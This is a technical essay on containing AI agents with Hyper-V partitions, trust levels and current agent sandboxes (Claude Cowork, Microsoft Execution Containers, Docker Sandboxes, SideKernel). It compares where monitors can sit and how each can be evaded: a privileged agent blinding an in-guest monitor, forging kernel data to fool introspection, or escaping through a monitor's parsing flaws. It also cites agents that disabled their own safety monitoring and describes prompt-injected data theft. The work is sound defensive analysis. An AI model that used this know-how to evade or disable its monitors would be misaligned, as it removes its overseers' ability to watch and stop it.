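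The parent therefore does not mediate device access in every configuration. The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) protects the rest of the machine from a directly assigned device. It translates memory addresses for devices, which can bypass the processor's own translation tables. Without an IOMMU, an attacker in the guest could make an assigned drive copy its data over the parent's memory. Hyper-V configures the IOMMU so that the device can reach its own guest's memory but not the host's or another guest's.

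*PCI passthru on Hyper-V* (Mukesh R, 2026), a proposal to let a Linux parent assign devices, describes two ways to set the IOMMU's mappings. The IOMMU can use the guest's second-level table, so that the same entries apply to the device and the guest's processor. Or the parent can add and remove pages for the IOMMU separately, through hypercalls, which is the method the proposal adds. The separate method needs more care, because if the parent takes a page back from the guest, it has to remove the page from both the second-level table and the IOMMU's mappings.

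An IOMMU can also translate only the traffic that reaches it. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* describes a guest's network card writing to an address that belongs to the host's disk controller in the physical machine. The connection between the two devices might deliver the write straight to the disk controller without sending it through the IOMMU. Microsoft's *Plan for deploying devices by using Discrete Device Assignment* therefore requires hardware that lets Hyper-V force all such traffic through the IOMMU.

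Even then, nothing checks what the guest tells the device to do. Microsoft warns that the guest can use all the device's functions, including firmware updates, and advises owners to assign devices only to virtual machines whose users they trust. Firmware installed by the guest could remain on the device after the owner deletes the virtual machine.

Microsoft's *Discrete Device Assignment* (2015) recounts that its engineers built a version of this feature in 2009 and 2010 to test the hypervisor, but kept it out of products, mainly because it was hard to prove that the system would stay secure and stable. An error on the connection to a device made most computers crash or restart, so a guest that could cause one could bring down the whole machine. Microsoft changed its mind because customers wanted fast drives and GPUs in virtual machines that ran part of their own infrastructure. It still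 recommended that only the host's administrators control a virtual machine with an assigned drive. An agent that constantly reads text from strangers fits that recommendation poorly, even if an administrator started it.

The parent can still take the device back at any time. The guest has 60 seconds to shut the device down cleanly, and then Hyper-V removes it regardless. But while the device is attached, the parent can't save the virtual machine's running state to restore later, as an operator might want to do before letting an agent try something risky.

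### What each convenience adds

A virtual machine with only a disk is awkward to use. Windows Sandbox, a disposable Windows desktop in a small virtual machine, can also share the host's folders, clipboard, printers, microphone and webcam, according to Microsoft. Each of these features needs code on the host to read what the guest sends, and much of this input is more complicated than a block number.

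With a shared folder, for example, the guest asks for files by name. The host has to interpret the name, check that the path stays inside the folder, decide how to treat links that point elsewhere, and handle two programs changing the same file. A worker process can include two different file servers for this. The files also belong to the host, so even a valid request can do harm. An agent with permission to write to the folder could replace a script that the owner later runs outside the virtual machine. Microsoft warns that sharing host folders may let malicious software affect the system or steal data.

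The clipboard can hold plain text, formatted text or images, and each format needs code to read it. To show the guest's screen, the host processes a stream of images and drawing commands from the guest. A virtual switch in the parent's kernel reads each packet's header to decide where to send it. Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox configuration* cautions that a virtual GPU may increase the attack surface (the code that hostile input can reach) and that networking can expose the internal network to untrusted programs. Windows Sandbox turns both on by default.

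Microsoft advises administrators to configure only the devices that a virtual machine needs. The website agent needs a disk and some network access, but not a printer or a webcam. Its owner can also avoid a shared folder by copying the site's files onto the virtual disk before the agent starts.

If the owner retrieves the finished site by opening the virtual disk in the parent, the parent's file system has to read structures the agent may have altered. That exposes the parent to the kind of complicated input that the block interface had kept out. It would be safer to open the disk in a second virtual machine and copy out only the files the owner wants.

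### Why disk requests are easy to check

The parent can check disk requests reliably because the protocol is fixed. The client and the provider agree on a version when they open the channel, and after that, each part of a message has a set place and meaning. If a message doesn't fit, the provider can refuse it without guessing what the guest intended. Older guests make this slightly harder because the provider has to keep code for the versions they use.

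There are also few types of request. A disk has to read blocks, write them, report its size and do a handful of other things. Programmers can specify exactly what a valid request of each type looks like and test edge cases, such as a read that ends one block past the end of the disk. The guest's own operating system reduces everything programs do with files to these few commands before anything reaches the parent.

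The child's outright ownership of its virtual disk helps most. The parent has to check that block 1,000,000 is on the disk, but not whether the agent should be reading it, because the agent may use every block. If the agent wipes the disk, it destroys its own copy of the site, and the owner can start again from the original. The child still shares the physical drive's speed with the other partitions, so the parent may need to limit how fast the child can read and write.

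Network requests also use a fixed protocol with few message types, but they go to systems the child doesn't own. When the website agent uploads its new home page, the parent can check that the packets are well formed and that the agent is allowed to contact that address. But whether the upload causes harm depends on what the page says, just as the harm from many tool calls depends on their content.

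## Keeping monitoring tools out of the agent's reach

The parent's checks on device requests won't catch a bad edit to the home page or a suspicious command, so the owner also needs a monitor that watches what the agent does. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These incidents are a good reason to keep monitors outside an agent's permissions.

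Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, studied where to put programs that watch a computer for signs of a break-in. An attacker can defeat such a program by disguising the attack or by tampering with the program itself. A monitor that runs close to what it watches sees more, so it is harder to fool, but it is also easier to tamper with. Hyper-V offers three places for a monitor:

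| Where the monitor runs | What it can see | What it can stop | What must fail before the agent can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the guest, beside the agent | Programs, commands and files by name | A single command or file access | The guest's access controls (nothing, if the agent is an administrator) |
| In the parent partition | The guest's memory, registers, disk blocks and network packets | The whole guest, one of its devices, or access to chosen memory pages | The hypervisor or the parent's software |
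| In a more privileged layer of the same guest | The guest's memory and some processor events | Access to chosen memory pages, including running code from them | The hypervisor, the parent, or the layer's own code |

### Beside the agent

Most security software runs on the machine it protects. It gets its information from that machine's operating system, so it works with details people recognise, such as a program's name and the file it opened. It can block one command and let the agent continue with the rest of the job.

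Only the guest's kernel protects a monitor that runs inside the guest. If the agent runs under an ordinary account, the kernel can stop it from editing the monitor's files or ending its process. But an owner may give the agent administrator rights so that it can install software, and those rights usually cover the monitor too. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warn that an attacker who controls the machine can easily blind a monitor on it or make it report false information. Moving the monitor into the kernel helps only somewhat, because many operating systems let privileged programs change the kernel, and some software stops working if the owner disables this. Records that the monitor sent to another machine before the agent took control are still reliable, but later ones may not be.

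The same weakness affects other protections inside a guest. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for the virtual machine in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Only two of them operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent gained full administrator rights. Anthropic kept the other four minimal because these two provide most of the isolation.

A monitor inside the guest also tends to fail open, meaning the agent carries on unwatched if the monitor crashes. The owner could instead watch the guest's network traffic from another machine, where the agent can't interfere, but this wouldn't reveal actions that send no packets, such as deleting every image on the agent's copy of the site.

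### Looking in from the parent

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed moving the monitor out of the guest while still letting it read the guest's memory and registers. They called this virtual machine introspection and built a prototype, Livewire, that detected real attacks. Introspection relies on isolation from the guest, access to its state and the ability to interrupt the guest, all of which Hyper-V's parent partition has.

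If the monitor crashes, the parent can suspend the guest until the monitor is running again, so the system fails closed. The parent can also save a copy of the guest's whole state for investigators, or compare the running guest with a copy the owner knows to be good.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum assumed that a hypervisor is simple enough to implement correctly, and they cited two with roughly 30,000 lines of code. A monitor in Hyper-V's parent partition depends on the hypervisor and also on the partition's own software, which is much larger and on a personal laptop includes the owner's browser and email.

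### The semantic gap

A monitor in the parent receives pages of memory, register values, disk blocks and packets, but the owner wants to know about programs, files and users. Researchers call the difference the semantic gap. To list the programs running in the website agent's guest, for example, the monitor has to do roughly the following:

1. It reads the guest's registers to find the page tables that the guest's kernel is using.
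2. It works out where that version of the kernel keeps its list of running programs.
3. It translates that location through the guest's page tables and then through the parent's own record of the guest's memory.
4. It reads the bytes there and interprets some of them as a program's number, some as its name, and some as the address of the next entry.
5. It follows that address and repeats the work until it reaches the end of the list.

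An update to the guest's kernel can move any of these fields, so the monitor needs the layout for the guest's exact kernel version. It also has to interpret the guest's file system to work out what a write to block 1,000,000 changed. Some structures, such as network protocols and common file system formats, are the same in many operating systems, which makes them easier to reconstruct.

A monitor that reads memory once a minute may miss a program that runs for two seconds. It can also have the hypervisor intercept specific guest actions, but too many intercepts would make the guest very slow. Adding monitoring functions to the hypervisor is risky too, since a bug in them could break the isolation that the monitor depends on. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore reused their hypervisor's existing mechanisms wherever they could.

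An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can falsify the data structures that the monitor reads, and so hide part of the guest's state from it. The monitor can still search memory for known patterns of hostile code and block access to devices and sensitive memory, because these checks depend less on how the kernel arranges its data.

Falsified data can also damage the monitor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum treat everything from the guest as tainted because a badly formed value could exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. If the monitor runs in Hyper-V's parent partition, such a flaw could give the agent a foothold outside the guest. The owner can limit the damage by running the monitor with few rights, or by copying the guest's memory into a separate virtual machine and analysing it there.

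Intentions are harder to reconstruct than files or programs. Suppose the monitor correctly determines that a program read 400 files and sent 30 megabytes to an outside server. That could be a backup the owner requested or theft. The owner's request and the model's replies would help the monitor decide which, and both are ordinary text in the agent loop. If the loop runs in the parent, a monitor there can read this text directly. But a tool call that runs a build script doesn't show what the script does, so the monitor also needs information from inside the guest.

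### Two trust levels in one partition

Hyper-V can also divide a single partition into layers. Microsoft's *Virtual Secure Mode* describes these layers as virtual trust levels, or VTLs, numbered upwards from the least privileged. The agent and the guest's ordinary operating system, including its kernel, would run in VTL0. A monitor could run in VTL1 of the same guest. The levels share the guest's memory, but the hypervisor keeps separate access rights for each. It sets them up as follows:

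1. The partition starts with only VTL0 running. Software there makes a hypercall to enable VTL1, which works only if the partition has the necessary privileges.
2. A second hypercall enables VTL1 on a virtual processor and sets the state in which it will start. The processor now has a private set of certain registers for each level, including the ones that determine which instruction runs next and which page tables apply.
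3. Software in VTL1 turns on memory protection by setting a flag that nobody can change afterwards.
4. VTL1 makes further hypercalls to restrict what VTL0 may do with particular guest pages.
5. If VTL0 tries something that these restrictions forbid, the processor stops it, and the hypervisor sends VTL1 an intercept. VTL1 can return an error or carry out the access on VTL0's behalf.

By default, both levels have full access to every page. The monitor might then set these restrictions:

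| Guest page | Contents | What VTL0 may do | If the guest's kernel writes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The home page that the agent is editing | Read, write | The write goes ahead |
| 21 | Part of the guest kernel's code | Read, execute | VTL1 receives an intercept |
| 22 | The monitor's rules and log | Nothing | VTL1 receives an intercept |

The guest's kernel can't gain access to page 22 by changing its own page tables, because the hypervisor's tables still apply. It can't relax the restriction through a call to the hypervisor either, because a level can't set its own access rights. An agent with full administrator rights in VTL0 therefore can't read or change the monitor's log in memory.

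Microsoft also blocked some less direct attacks. VTL0 cannot interrupt VTL1, which keeps the processor until its own code returns control. Restarting the guest doesn't expose the monitor's secrets, because the hypervisor by default zeroes the partition's memory first. VTL1 can also prevent VTL0 from starting or resetting a virtual processor. But VTL0 performs the first steps of the setup, so the owner must finish those steps before the agent starts. Otherwise, an attacker who already controlled the kernel could interfere with what went into VTL1.

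This arrangement suits simple rules about memory. For example, VTL1 can let code in a page run in an ordinary program but not in the kernel. A monitor could use this to ensure that only code it has checked runs in the kernel, while the agent continues to write and run its own scripts.

Isolating the monitor from the guest doesn't close the semantic gap. The monitor can read the guest's memory, but it still has to interpret the kernel's data structures. The kernel could report opened files and new programs to the monitor, but an attacker who controlled the kernel could falsify or stop those reports. The monitor's code and existing log would be safe, but any new information it received might be wrong.

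Microsoft introduced this mechanism in Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 for security features such as Credential Guard, which protects sign-in secrets. The parent partition can use it too. BSI, Germany's federal information security office, describes a root (parent) partition that runs ordinary Windows in VTL0 and a small secure environment in VTL1. This could give a monitor's secrets in the parent some protection even from the parent's own kernel.

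### Companies' security software and Claude Cowork

Many companies monitor their employees' computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. It watches programs and files for signs of an attack, reports to a security team and can often intervene. When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, which runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, their security teams asked Anthropic why their EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic found that the isolation that contained Claude also shut out the EDR software, which could detect only an opaque hypervisor process on the host. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* confirms that the virtual machine excludes such tools by design.

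The EDR software was well placed to resist tampering, but it could list only the host's own programs and had no means of reconstructing what was happening in the guest. A second copy inside the guest might provide this information, but it would run beside the agent and depend on the guest's kernel for protection.

Anthropic's first remedy was to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records of what software does. Anthropic acknowledged that this is "not the same as live monitoring". If a script sends customer records to a stranger in ten seconds, an administrator who retrieves the log an hour later can investigate the theft but can't stop it. Anthropic also warns that when hostile text in a tool's output leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

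The export is now faster. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* described a real-time stream of events that a company can send to its own alerting tools. The events record which tool ran, how long it took, whether it succeeded, and whether the user approved it or existing permissions allowed it. Events from the same prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct what Claude did in response to that prompt.

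By default, companies get a much weaker monitor than the phrase "real-time stream" suggests. Cowork sends nothing until an administrator sets up a destination, and current versions then send only metadata. A security team would learn that Claude ran a command successfully, but not what the command was. To see commands and most file paths, the company has to change a setting on its employees' devices, and even then sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app send only metadata. The metadata-only default is reasonable because prompts and commands can contain private information or passwords.

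According to Anthropic, the program that sends the events normally runs on the user's device. If a session runs in Cowork's virtual machine and the user's company restricts network access, Cowork still lets the virtual machine contact the company's collector. This suggests that some events may be sent from inside the virtual machine, where an agent with enough rights might interfere with them. Once an event reaches the collector, the agent can change it only if it has access to the collector.

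Anthropic has also added Cowork to its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced the beta for Enterprise customers. It gives them a transcript of each session from Anthropic's servers, including prompts, responses and tool calls. The architecture overview, which predates this change, says that Cowork activity doesn't appear in the Compliance API, audit logs or data exports. Neither the announcement nor the November page on monitoring mentions audit logs or data exports, so Cowork may still be missing from those.

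The stream and the transcripts both record the session's prompts, replies and tool calls. If Claude runs a script, a company with the right settings can see the command that started it. Anthropic doesn't say that either record lists the programs the script then starts inside the virtual machine. On an ordinary computer, EDR software would normally watch such programs. The stream could still trigger an alert in time for someone to stop a long task, but probably not a ten-second one.

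### When the host cannot read the guest

With Cowork, the host could read the guest's memory if somebody wrote software to do it. A confidential virtual machine prevents this. *Confidential VMs on Azure* (Perezvargas, 2023) explains how Microsoft changed Hyper-V to protect a guest from its host.

The processor encrypts the guest's private memory with a key unique to that guest and stores the key where neither the hypervisor nor the parent can read it. It also protects the guest's registers and checks how the guest's addresses map to physical memory, so the host can't rearrange the guest's pages unless the guest accepts the change. Some AMD and Intel processors can do this.

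Device requests then need an extra step. To write the home page to disk, the guest copies the data from private memory into a memory page it has marked as shared, and the parent collects it from there. If the guest also encrypts its disk, the parent handles only scrambled data.

The parent can no longer emulate devices for the guest, because that requires reading and changing the guest's registers. Microsoft moved this work into a paravisor, a layer inside the guest that has more privilege than the guest's operating system. The paravisor also checks interrupts from the hypervisor before passing them on, in case the host is trying to disrupt the guest.

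The guest can't rely on the host to confirm that these protections are real, so the system uses a process called attestation. When the guest starts, the hardware measures the loaded software and signs a report of the result. The paravisor sends the report to a checking service, and the virtual machine won't start if the check fails. Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the aim as a smaller trusted computing base in which users can confirm the state of every piece of software. For the guest's secrets, that base no longer includes the parent's copy of Windows, its drivers or its management software.

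*OpenHCL* (Perezvargas, 2024) introduced Microsoft's open-source paravisor, which combines Linux with device software written in Rust and runs in VTL2. Microsoft's specification says that Hyper-V implements only two of sixteen possible trust levels, but VTL2 is a third, so the specification is probably out of date on this point. According to *OpenHCL* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024), a talk summary, Azure already uses the paravisor, which can also provide services to ordinary virtual machines.

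If the host can't read the guest, it also can't inspect the guest for oversight. The Linux kernel documentation gives a small example. When an ordinary guest configures certain devices, Hyper-V reads the guest's instructions to determine the intended access. Encryption prevents this in a confidential guest, so the guest has to describe the access in a hypercall, and Hyper-V acts on that description.

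A monitor in the parent partition could track how much data the guest sends and which addresses it contacts, but it would have to rely on the guest's own reports about its files and programs. The parent could still stop the guest, because it provides the guest's devices and manages its resources, but it would have much less evidence for deciding when to do so.

A bank that runs an agent on a rented cloud server may want to hide its data from the provider and still watch the agent. The bank could put a monitor inside the guest, at a higher trust level than the agent's operating system.

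OpenHCL would be a good place for such a monitor because the guest's operating system can't read OpenHCL's memory. The monitor might also see device requests before they leave the virtual machine, since a diagram in newer Linux kernel documentation shows OpenHCL relaying VMBus messages for the guest. Microsoft presents OpenHCL as a provider of devices and security services, so the bank would have to add the monitor itself and find a cloud provider willing to run its version.

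A flaw in this monitor would also do less damage than a flaw in the parent. The hypervisor has to protect itself from a malicious paravisor just as it does from a malicious guest, so an attacker who took over the monitor would control one virtual machine, not the whole host. Attestation could show the bank that the right monitor had started, but not that its code could safely handle any input the agent might send it.

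## Where current agent products draw the boundary

So far, the website agent has run entirely inside one child partition. Many products instead split an agent between the guest and the host. The agent loop, the commands and scripts that the model writes, the local tool servers and the login credentials can each be in either place, but a hypervisor limits only what runs in the guest. Products also differ in who writes the rules and who can make an exception while the agent is working.

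### Claude Cowork's first design

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is designed for users who can read shell commands. It runs on the user's machine, with a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Commands in the sandbox can read files, but they can write only in the project folder, and the network is blocked by default. The sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. However, a program outside the sandbox decides whether it applies to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run without it. A programmer has a fair chance of spotting a bad request. Anthropic didn't expect that of the office workers it designed Cowork for, who mostly can't read shell commands, so it wanted a boundary for Cowork that was always on.

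The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, files and list of running programs. On a Mac, it used Apple's Virtualization framework, and on Windows, the Host Compute Service, which lets ordinary programs start Hyper-V virtual machines. The agent loop, the generated code and the local MCP servers all ran in the guest. The only host folders the guest could access were Claude's settings folder and a workspace folder the user picked. The user's credentials stayed in the host's password store. The guest had only a session token with reduced rights, which could be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

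No component could exempt a command from the sandbox, because no part of the agent ran outside the virtual machine.

The workspace was still exposed, since the agent had to work on it. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-deletion mode would stop the website agent from deleting the site's images, but not from filling the home page with nonsense. Company administrators can also limit which folders staff may mount.

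### Why the loop moved to the host

The first design made Cowork unreliable. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says that if the virtual machine fails now, Claude can still use its file and web tools, while shell commands return "workspace unavailable" until it recovers. This is sensible because the commands don't fall back to running on the host.

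Anthropic also moved the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, where they were harder to audit and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. Some also had to run on the host to work with programs there, such as a database. Anthropic now treats a local server like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Two settings on managed devices let them turn off local servers and desktop extensions altogether.

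Anthropic says that moving the loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code that the agent runs. That reason is sound for code, but the agent does other things too:

| What the website agent does | First design | Current design | What limits it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the build script | Guest | Guest | The virtual machine |
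| Edits the home page with its file tool | Guest | Host | Cowork's permission system |
| Fetches a web page | Guest | Host | Cowork's permission system |
| Uses a local MCP server | Guest | Host | Cowork's permission system, then the server's own code |
| Processes the model's reply | Guest | Host | The loop's own code |

On a Windows laptop, the last four actions have moved from the child partition to the parent. That goes against Baker's advice to keep the parent minimal. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the loop's code would be on the host without having to escape the child partition.

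In the first design, a mistake in the file tool's path check could expose only the mounted folders, because the owner's passwords weren't in the guest. The check now runs in a program on the host. If that program has the ordinary rights of the user's account, a mistake could expose any file the user can open. Anthropic warns developers that a link inside an allowed folder can lead outside it, so the software has to follow links before it checks the path.

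The permission system is now part of the security mechanism, so Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor apply to it too. Anthropic's record is a reason for caution, because across its products the standard hypervisors and sandboxes were dependable and the parts that failed were ones the company had written itself.

Even so, the claim holds up well for generated code, the most important case because a script can attempt almost anything. Scripts still run in the guest, which also filters their network traffic and restricts their system calls. File requests are harder to check than requests for disk blocks, but there are only a few kinds.

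The claim is weakest for local MCP servers. If the user has installed a server that can delete records from a database on the host, the virtual machine doesn't stop the agent from using it. "Minimal" is a reasonable description if a company turns these servers off, but when a user has installed several, much of what the agent can do happens outside the virtual machine.

The move may also help oversight, because a monitor on the host can now read the loop's text directly.

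### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is a set of libraries that developers build into their own agents. According to Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, developers can use MXC to contain the model's code, a plugin, a tool or the whole agent. The developer therefore chooses whether the agent's loop runs inside or outside the container.

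Microsoft's example happens to be an agent that updates a website. The agent needs to read and write the site's files. It may also need to read the live server's configuration, but it shouldn't change it. Without a boundary, the agent might decide that editing the configuration is the fastest way to finish the job, and break the live site. With MXC, containment works roughly like this:

1. The developer or an administrator writes a policy. It lists the folders that the code may read, the folders it may change and the network destinations it may contact, and states whether it may use the clipboard or the screen.
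2. The agent's software passes MXC the policy, a command to run and a type of container.
3. MXC translates the policy into that container's own settings and starts the command inside it.
4. If the command tries to change the server configuration, the container refuses, whatever the model intended.

The policy stays outside the container, so the code inside can't give itself more access. This protection depends on keeping the model out of the first step. It would be lost if a developer let the loop fill in the list of folders from the model's reply.

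Each container can enforce only the parts of a single policy that its underlying technology supports. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of personal notes about the project, reports that MXC's Mac container can't allow or block network traffic by host name or address, so Microsoft's documentation suggests using a separate proxy for this. A developer who tests a policy on Windows therefore can't assume that it will give the same protection on a Mac.

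### What Microsoft released in October 2026

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC in June 2026 as a way to build containment into the operating system. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) described a range of options from process and session isolation to a disposable PC in Microsoft's cloud. Linux containers and microVMs, which fall between the two, were still planned. A microVM is a virtual machine with few devices and little code, so it starts fast and exposes less.

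Version 1.0 of the libraries came out on 7 October and runs everything on the user's own machine. The types of container were not equally finished:

| Isolation on Windows | What separates the code from the host | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Restrictions that the host's own kernel enforces | Stable in version 1.0 |
| Session | A separate Windows session, away from the user's desktop and clipboard | Experimental in August, unclear since |
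| Windows Sandbox or a Linux container | A virtual machine | Experimental in August, unclear since |
| MicroVM | A hypervisor | Still experimental in October |

The status of the middle two rows is unclear because published lists differ. In August, Microsoft marked all of these types except process isolation as experimental. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a developers' guide written days after the release, lists only microVMs as experimental. Loewen (2026), a Microsoft product manager, wrote in June that the company hoped to make its Linux containers for Windows generally available in the autumn.

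On Windows, MXC 1.0 defaults to the process container, which needs Windows 11 24H2 or later. The container restricts an ordinary program, much as Claude Code's sandbox does, but the program still uses the host's kernel, so a developer who keeps the default gets no hypervisor boundary.

During the preview, Microsoft warned on the project's page that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The warning was still there in August, when MXC on Windows could not yet block chosen paths or filter traffic by host. According to the notes on the project, Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the release. By then its documentation described how the Windows container enforces blocked paths.

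Removing the warning did not amount to a promise that MXC is a security boundary. The notes report no observed change to the containers at the time, and they still describe MXC as a guardrail against accidents, one that a determined attacker might get past. The project's page still has a narrower warning. MXC's audit mode records what a trusted program uses, to help a developer write a policy for it. CodeReport Global points out that this mode switches the sandbox off, so nobody should use it with untrusted code.

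GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, was an early user of MXC. When a user turns on the local sandbox with a command, the shell commands that Copilot starts have restricted access to files and the network (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes the same division for coding agents in general, with the agent in the user's own session and its tool calls and code in containers. Copilot's design resembles Cowork's current one, except that Copilot's commands run in a process sandbox. For stronger isolation, users can choose cloud sandboxing, which runs Copilot in a temporary Linux environment on GitHub's servers (GitHub, *About cloud and local sandboxes*).

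Companies could not yet manage all of this centrally in October. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that policies for MXC in Intune, Microsoft's device management service, would come "soon". Until then, the rules depend mostly on the agent's developer.

### Docker Sandboxes

Other products put the whole agent in a microVM, much as Cowork's first design put it in a full virtual machine. Cloud companies had already used microVMs to run short jobs for many customers on shared hardware. The best-known program for running them is Amazon's open-source Firecracker. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that Firecracker is used by two of Amazon's cloud services and by E2B and Vercel, which offer hosted sandboxes for agents.

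Google's gVisor isolates containers by handling most of a contained program's system calls itself, so the program has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service. Because the code runs on those servers, it can't harm the user's computer, but it also can't work on the files there.

Docker, whose software made containers popular, released Docker Sandboxes in January 2026. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five protections for the host:

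- **Hypervisor.** Each agent runs in its own microVM with its own Linux kernel. The agent may act as administrator there, because Docker doesn't rely on anything inside the guest to contain it.
- **Network.** Ordinary outbound connections go through a proxy on the host, which allows only the destinations that the policy lists. Sandboxes can't contact one another directly.
- **Docker Engine.** Coding agents often need to build and run containers. Access to the host's copy of Docker would give them control of the user's environment, so each microVM has a separate copy.
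- **Workspace.** The user decides how much of a project the agent can see and change.
- **Credentials.** A proxy on the host adds the keys for AI services to outgoing requests, so the keys never enter the guest.

The workspace setting makes the most difference in practice. In a sandbox started the usual way, the agent can read and write the user's current folder directly. Docker acknowledges that this leaves no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's files. Some project files run automatically when the owner commits a change, builds the site or opens the folder in an editor, so any code the agent had put in them would run on the host. Docker advises users to treat the files like a contribution from an untrusted stranger and review them before doing any of those things.

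Two modes are safer. In one, the agent gets no project folder from the host. In the other, called clone mode, the agent can read the project but makes its changes in a private copy, and they don't reach the host until the user fetches them. For the website job, clone mode would let the owner inspect the new home page before accepting it. The agent could still read everything in the project folder, though, including any file of passwords.

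Credentials have a similar gap, because Docker by default lets programs in the sandbox use the host's SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers. The keys stay on the host, so programs in the sandbox can't copy them, but any of those programs can have the host use the keys to log in or sign data. The website agent could therefore log in to the live server with its owner's key if the network policy allowed the connection.

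Local MCP servers are again outside the boundary. Docker runs the ones that users register through its gateway on the host. If such a server starts a container, it uses the host's copy of Docker, so the separate copy in the microVM provides no protection.

### SideKernel and its survey

Prasakis built SideKernel, an experimental microVM sandbox for Macs, at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It runs Claude Code in a small Linux guest on top of Apple's Virtualization framework. Prasakis treats the agent as the attacker and assumes it has full control of the guest, whatever the reason.

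The design has two boundaries. One protects the host from the guest, and the other protects the guest's data from outside theft, and outside systems from the agent. SideKernel is stronger on the first. The agent can read and write files in the user's current folder and can ask for other files, which the user must approve on the host. A proxy on the host keeps Claude's login out of the guest, except briefly if the user first logs in there. But the network control is just a switch that blocks everything except Anthropic's service. The website agent couldn't upload its work with the switch on, and with the switch off it could contact any address. SideKernel keeps no log of what the agent did or which addresses it contacted, and it has had no formal security review.

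Prasakis surveyed 80 people to find out why developers don't use sandboxes. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never done so. Among those who had never done so, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

The true rate of use is probably lower, because a third of the agent users worked in security. But 7 of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox considered the one built into their agent sufficient, so some of them may have had a process sandbox running and not counted it. Prasakis recruited partly through personal contacts and doesn't claim that the figures apply to developers in general.

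The 33 current and former users complained mostly about inconvenience. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting everything up from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Prasakis turned these complaints into 23 tests of whether a sandbox has a built-in way to do something, such as pasting an image or keeping installed software after a restart:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
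|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Docker and SideKernel tie even though Docker can limit the agent to chosen destinations and show which sites it contacted. SideKernel can do neither, which matters for containment, but it makes up the points on features such as copying and pasting. Prasakis also designed and ran the tests and built one of the products. The scores measure convenience, not how hard it is to escape from any of these sandboxes.

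### The designs compared, and what they cost

| Design | Agent loop | Generated code | Local tool servers | Credentials | Who sets the limits or widens them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork, first design | Guest | Guest | Guest | Host, with a session token in the guest | The user chose folders, but nobody could exempt a command |
| Cowork, current design | Host | Guest | Host | Host, with a session token in the guest | The user chooses folders, and administrators can restrict folders and servers |
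| MXC | Developer's choice | The chosen container | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | The developer or an administrator |
| Docker Sandboxes | Guest | Guest | Host, if registered through the gateway | Host, though the guest can use SSH keys | The user or their organisation |
| SideKernel | Guest | Guest | Guest, if part of Claude's plugins | Host | The user, who approves extra files and reopening the network |

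The designs agree most about credentials. Cowork, Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel all keep the user's main credentials on the host. This causes little inconvenience because the agent needs to use a login but not read it. The designs disagree about where to run the agent loop and the tool servers, which are less convenient to isolate.

The time and memory a sandbox needs depend on how much of a computer it has to imitate. Anthropic describes Claude Code's process sandbox as having low overhead and Cowork as requiring a full virtual machine boot. MicroVMs narrow this gap. According to the notes on MXC, Microsoft's figures for Nanvix, one of its experimental microVMs, are about 100 milliseconds to start running code and about 100 MB of memory. The quick start relies on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows, so on Linux the microVM boots from scratch every time. A guest with a full set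 of programming tools and its own copy of Docker would need considerably more memory.

In Prasakis's survey, only 4 of the 33 current and former users said that their sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine, half as many as had trouble with networking.

Lost functions are harder to avoid. A Linux guest on a Mac can't test Mac applications or run some Mac commands. None of the five sandboxes that Prasakis tested notified programs in the guest when someone edited a shared file on the host, so if the website's owner corrected a typo on the host, a preview program in the guest that relied on those notifications wouldn't update the page. A full virtual machine can also shut out a company's security software and any local database that the agent needs. Anthropic could have kept the stronger boundary of Cowork's first design by accepting some of these losses, but the product would have stopped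 completely whenever its virtual machine did.

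## How a mediating layer handles tool calls

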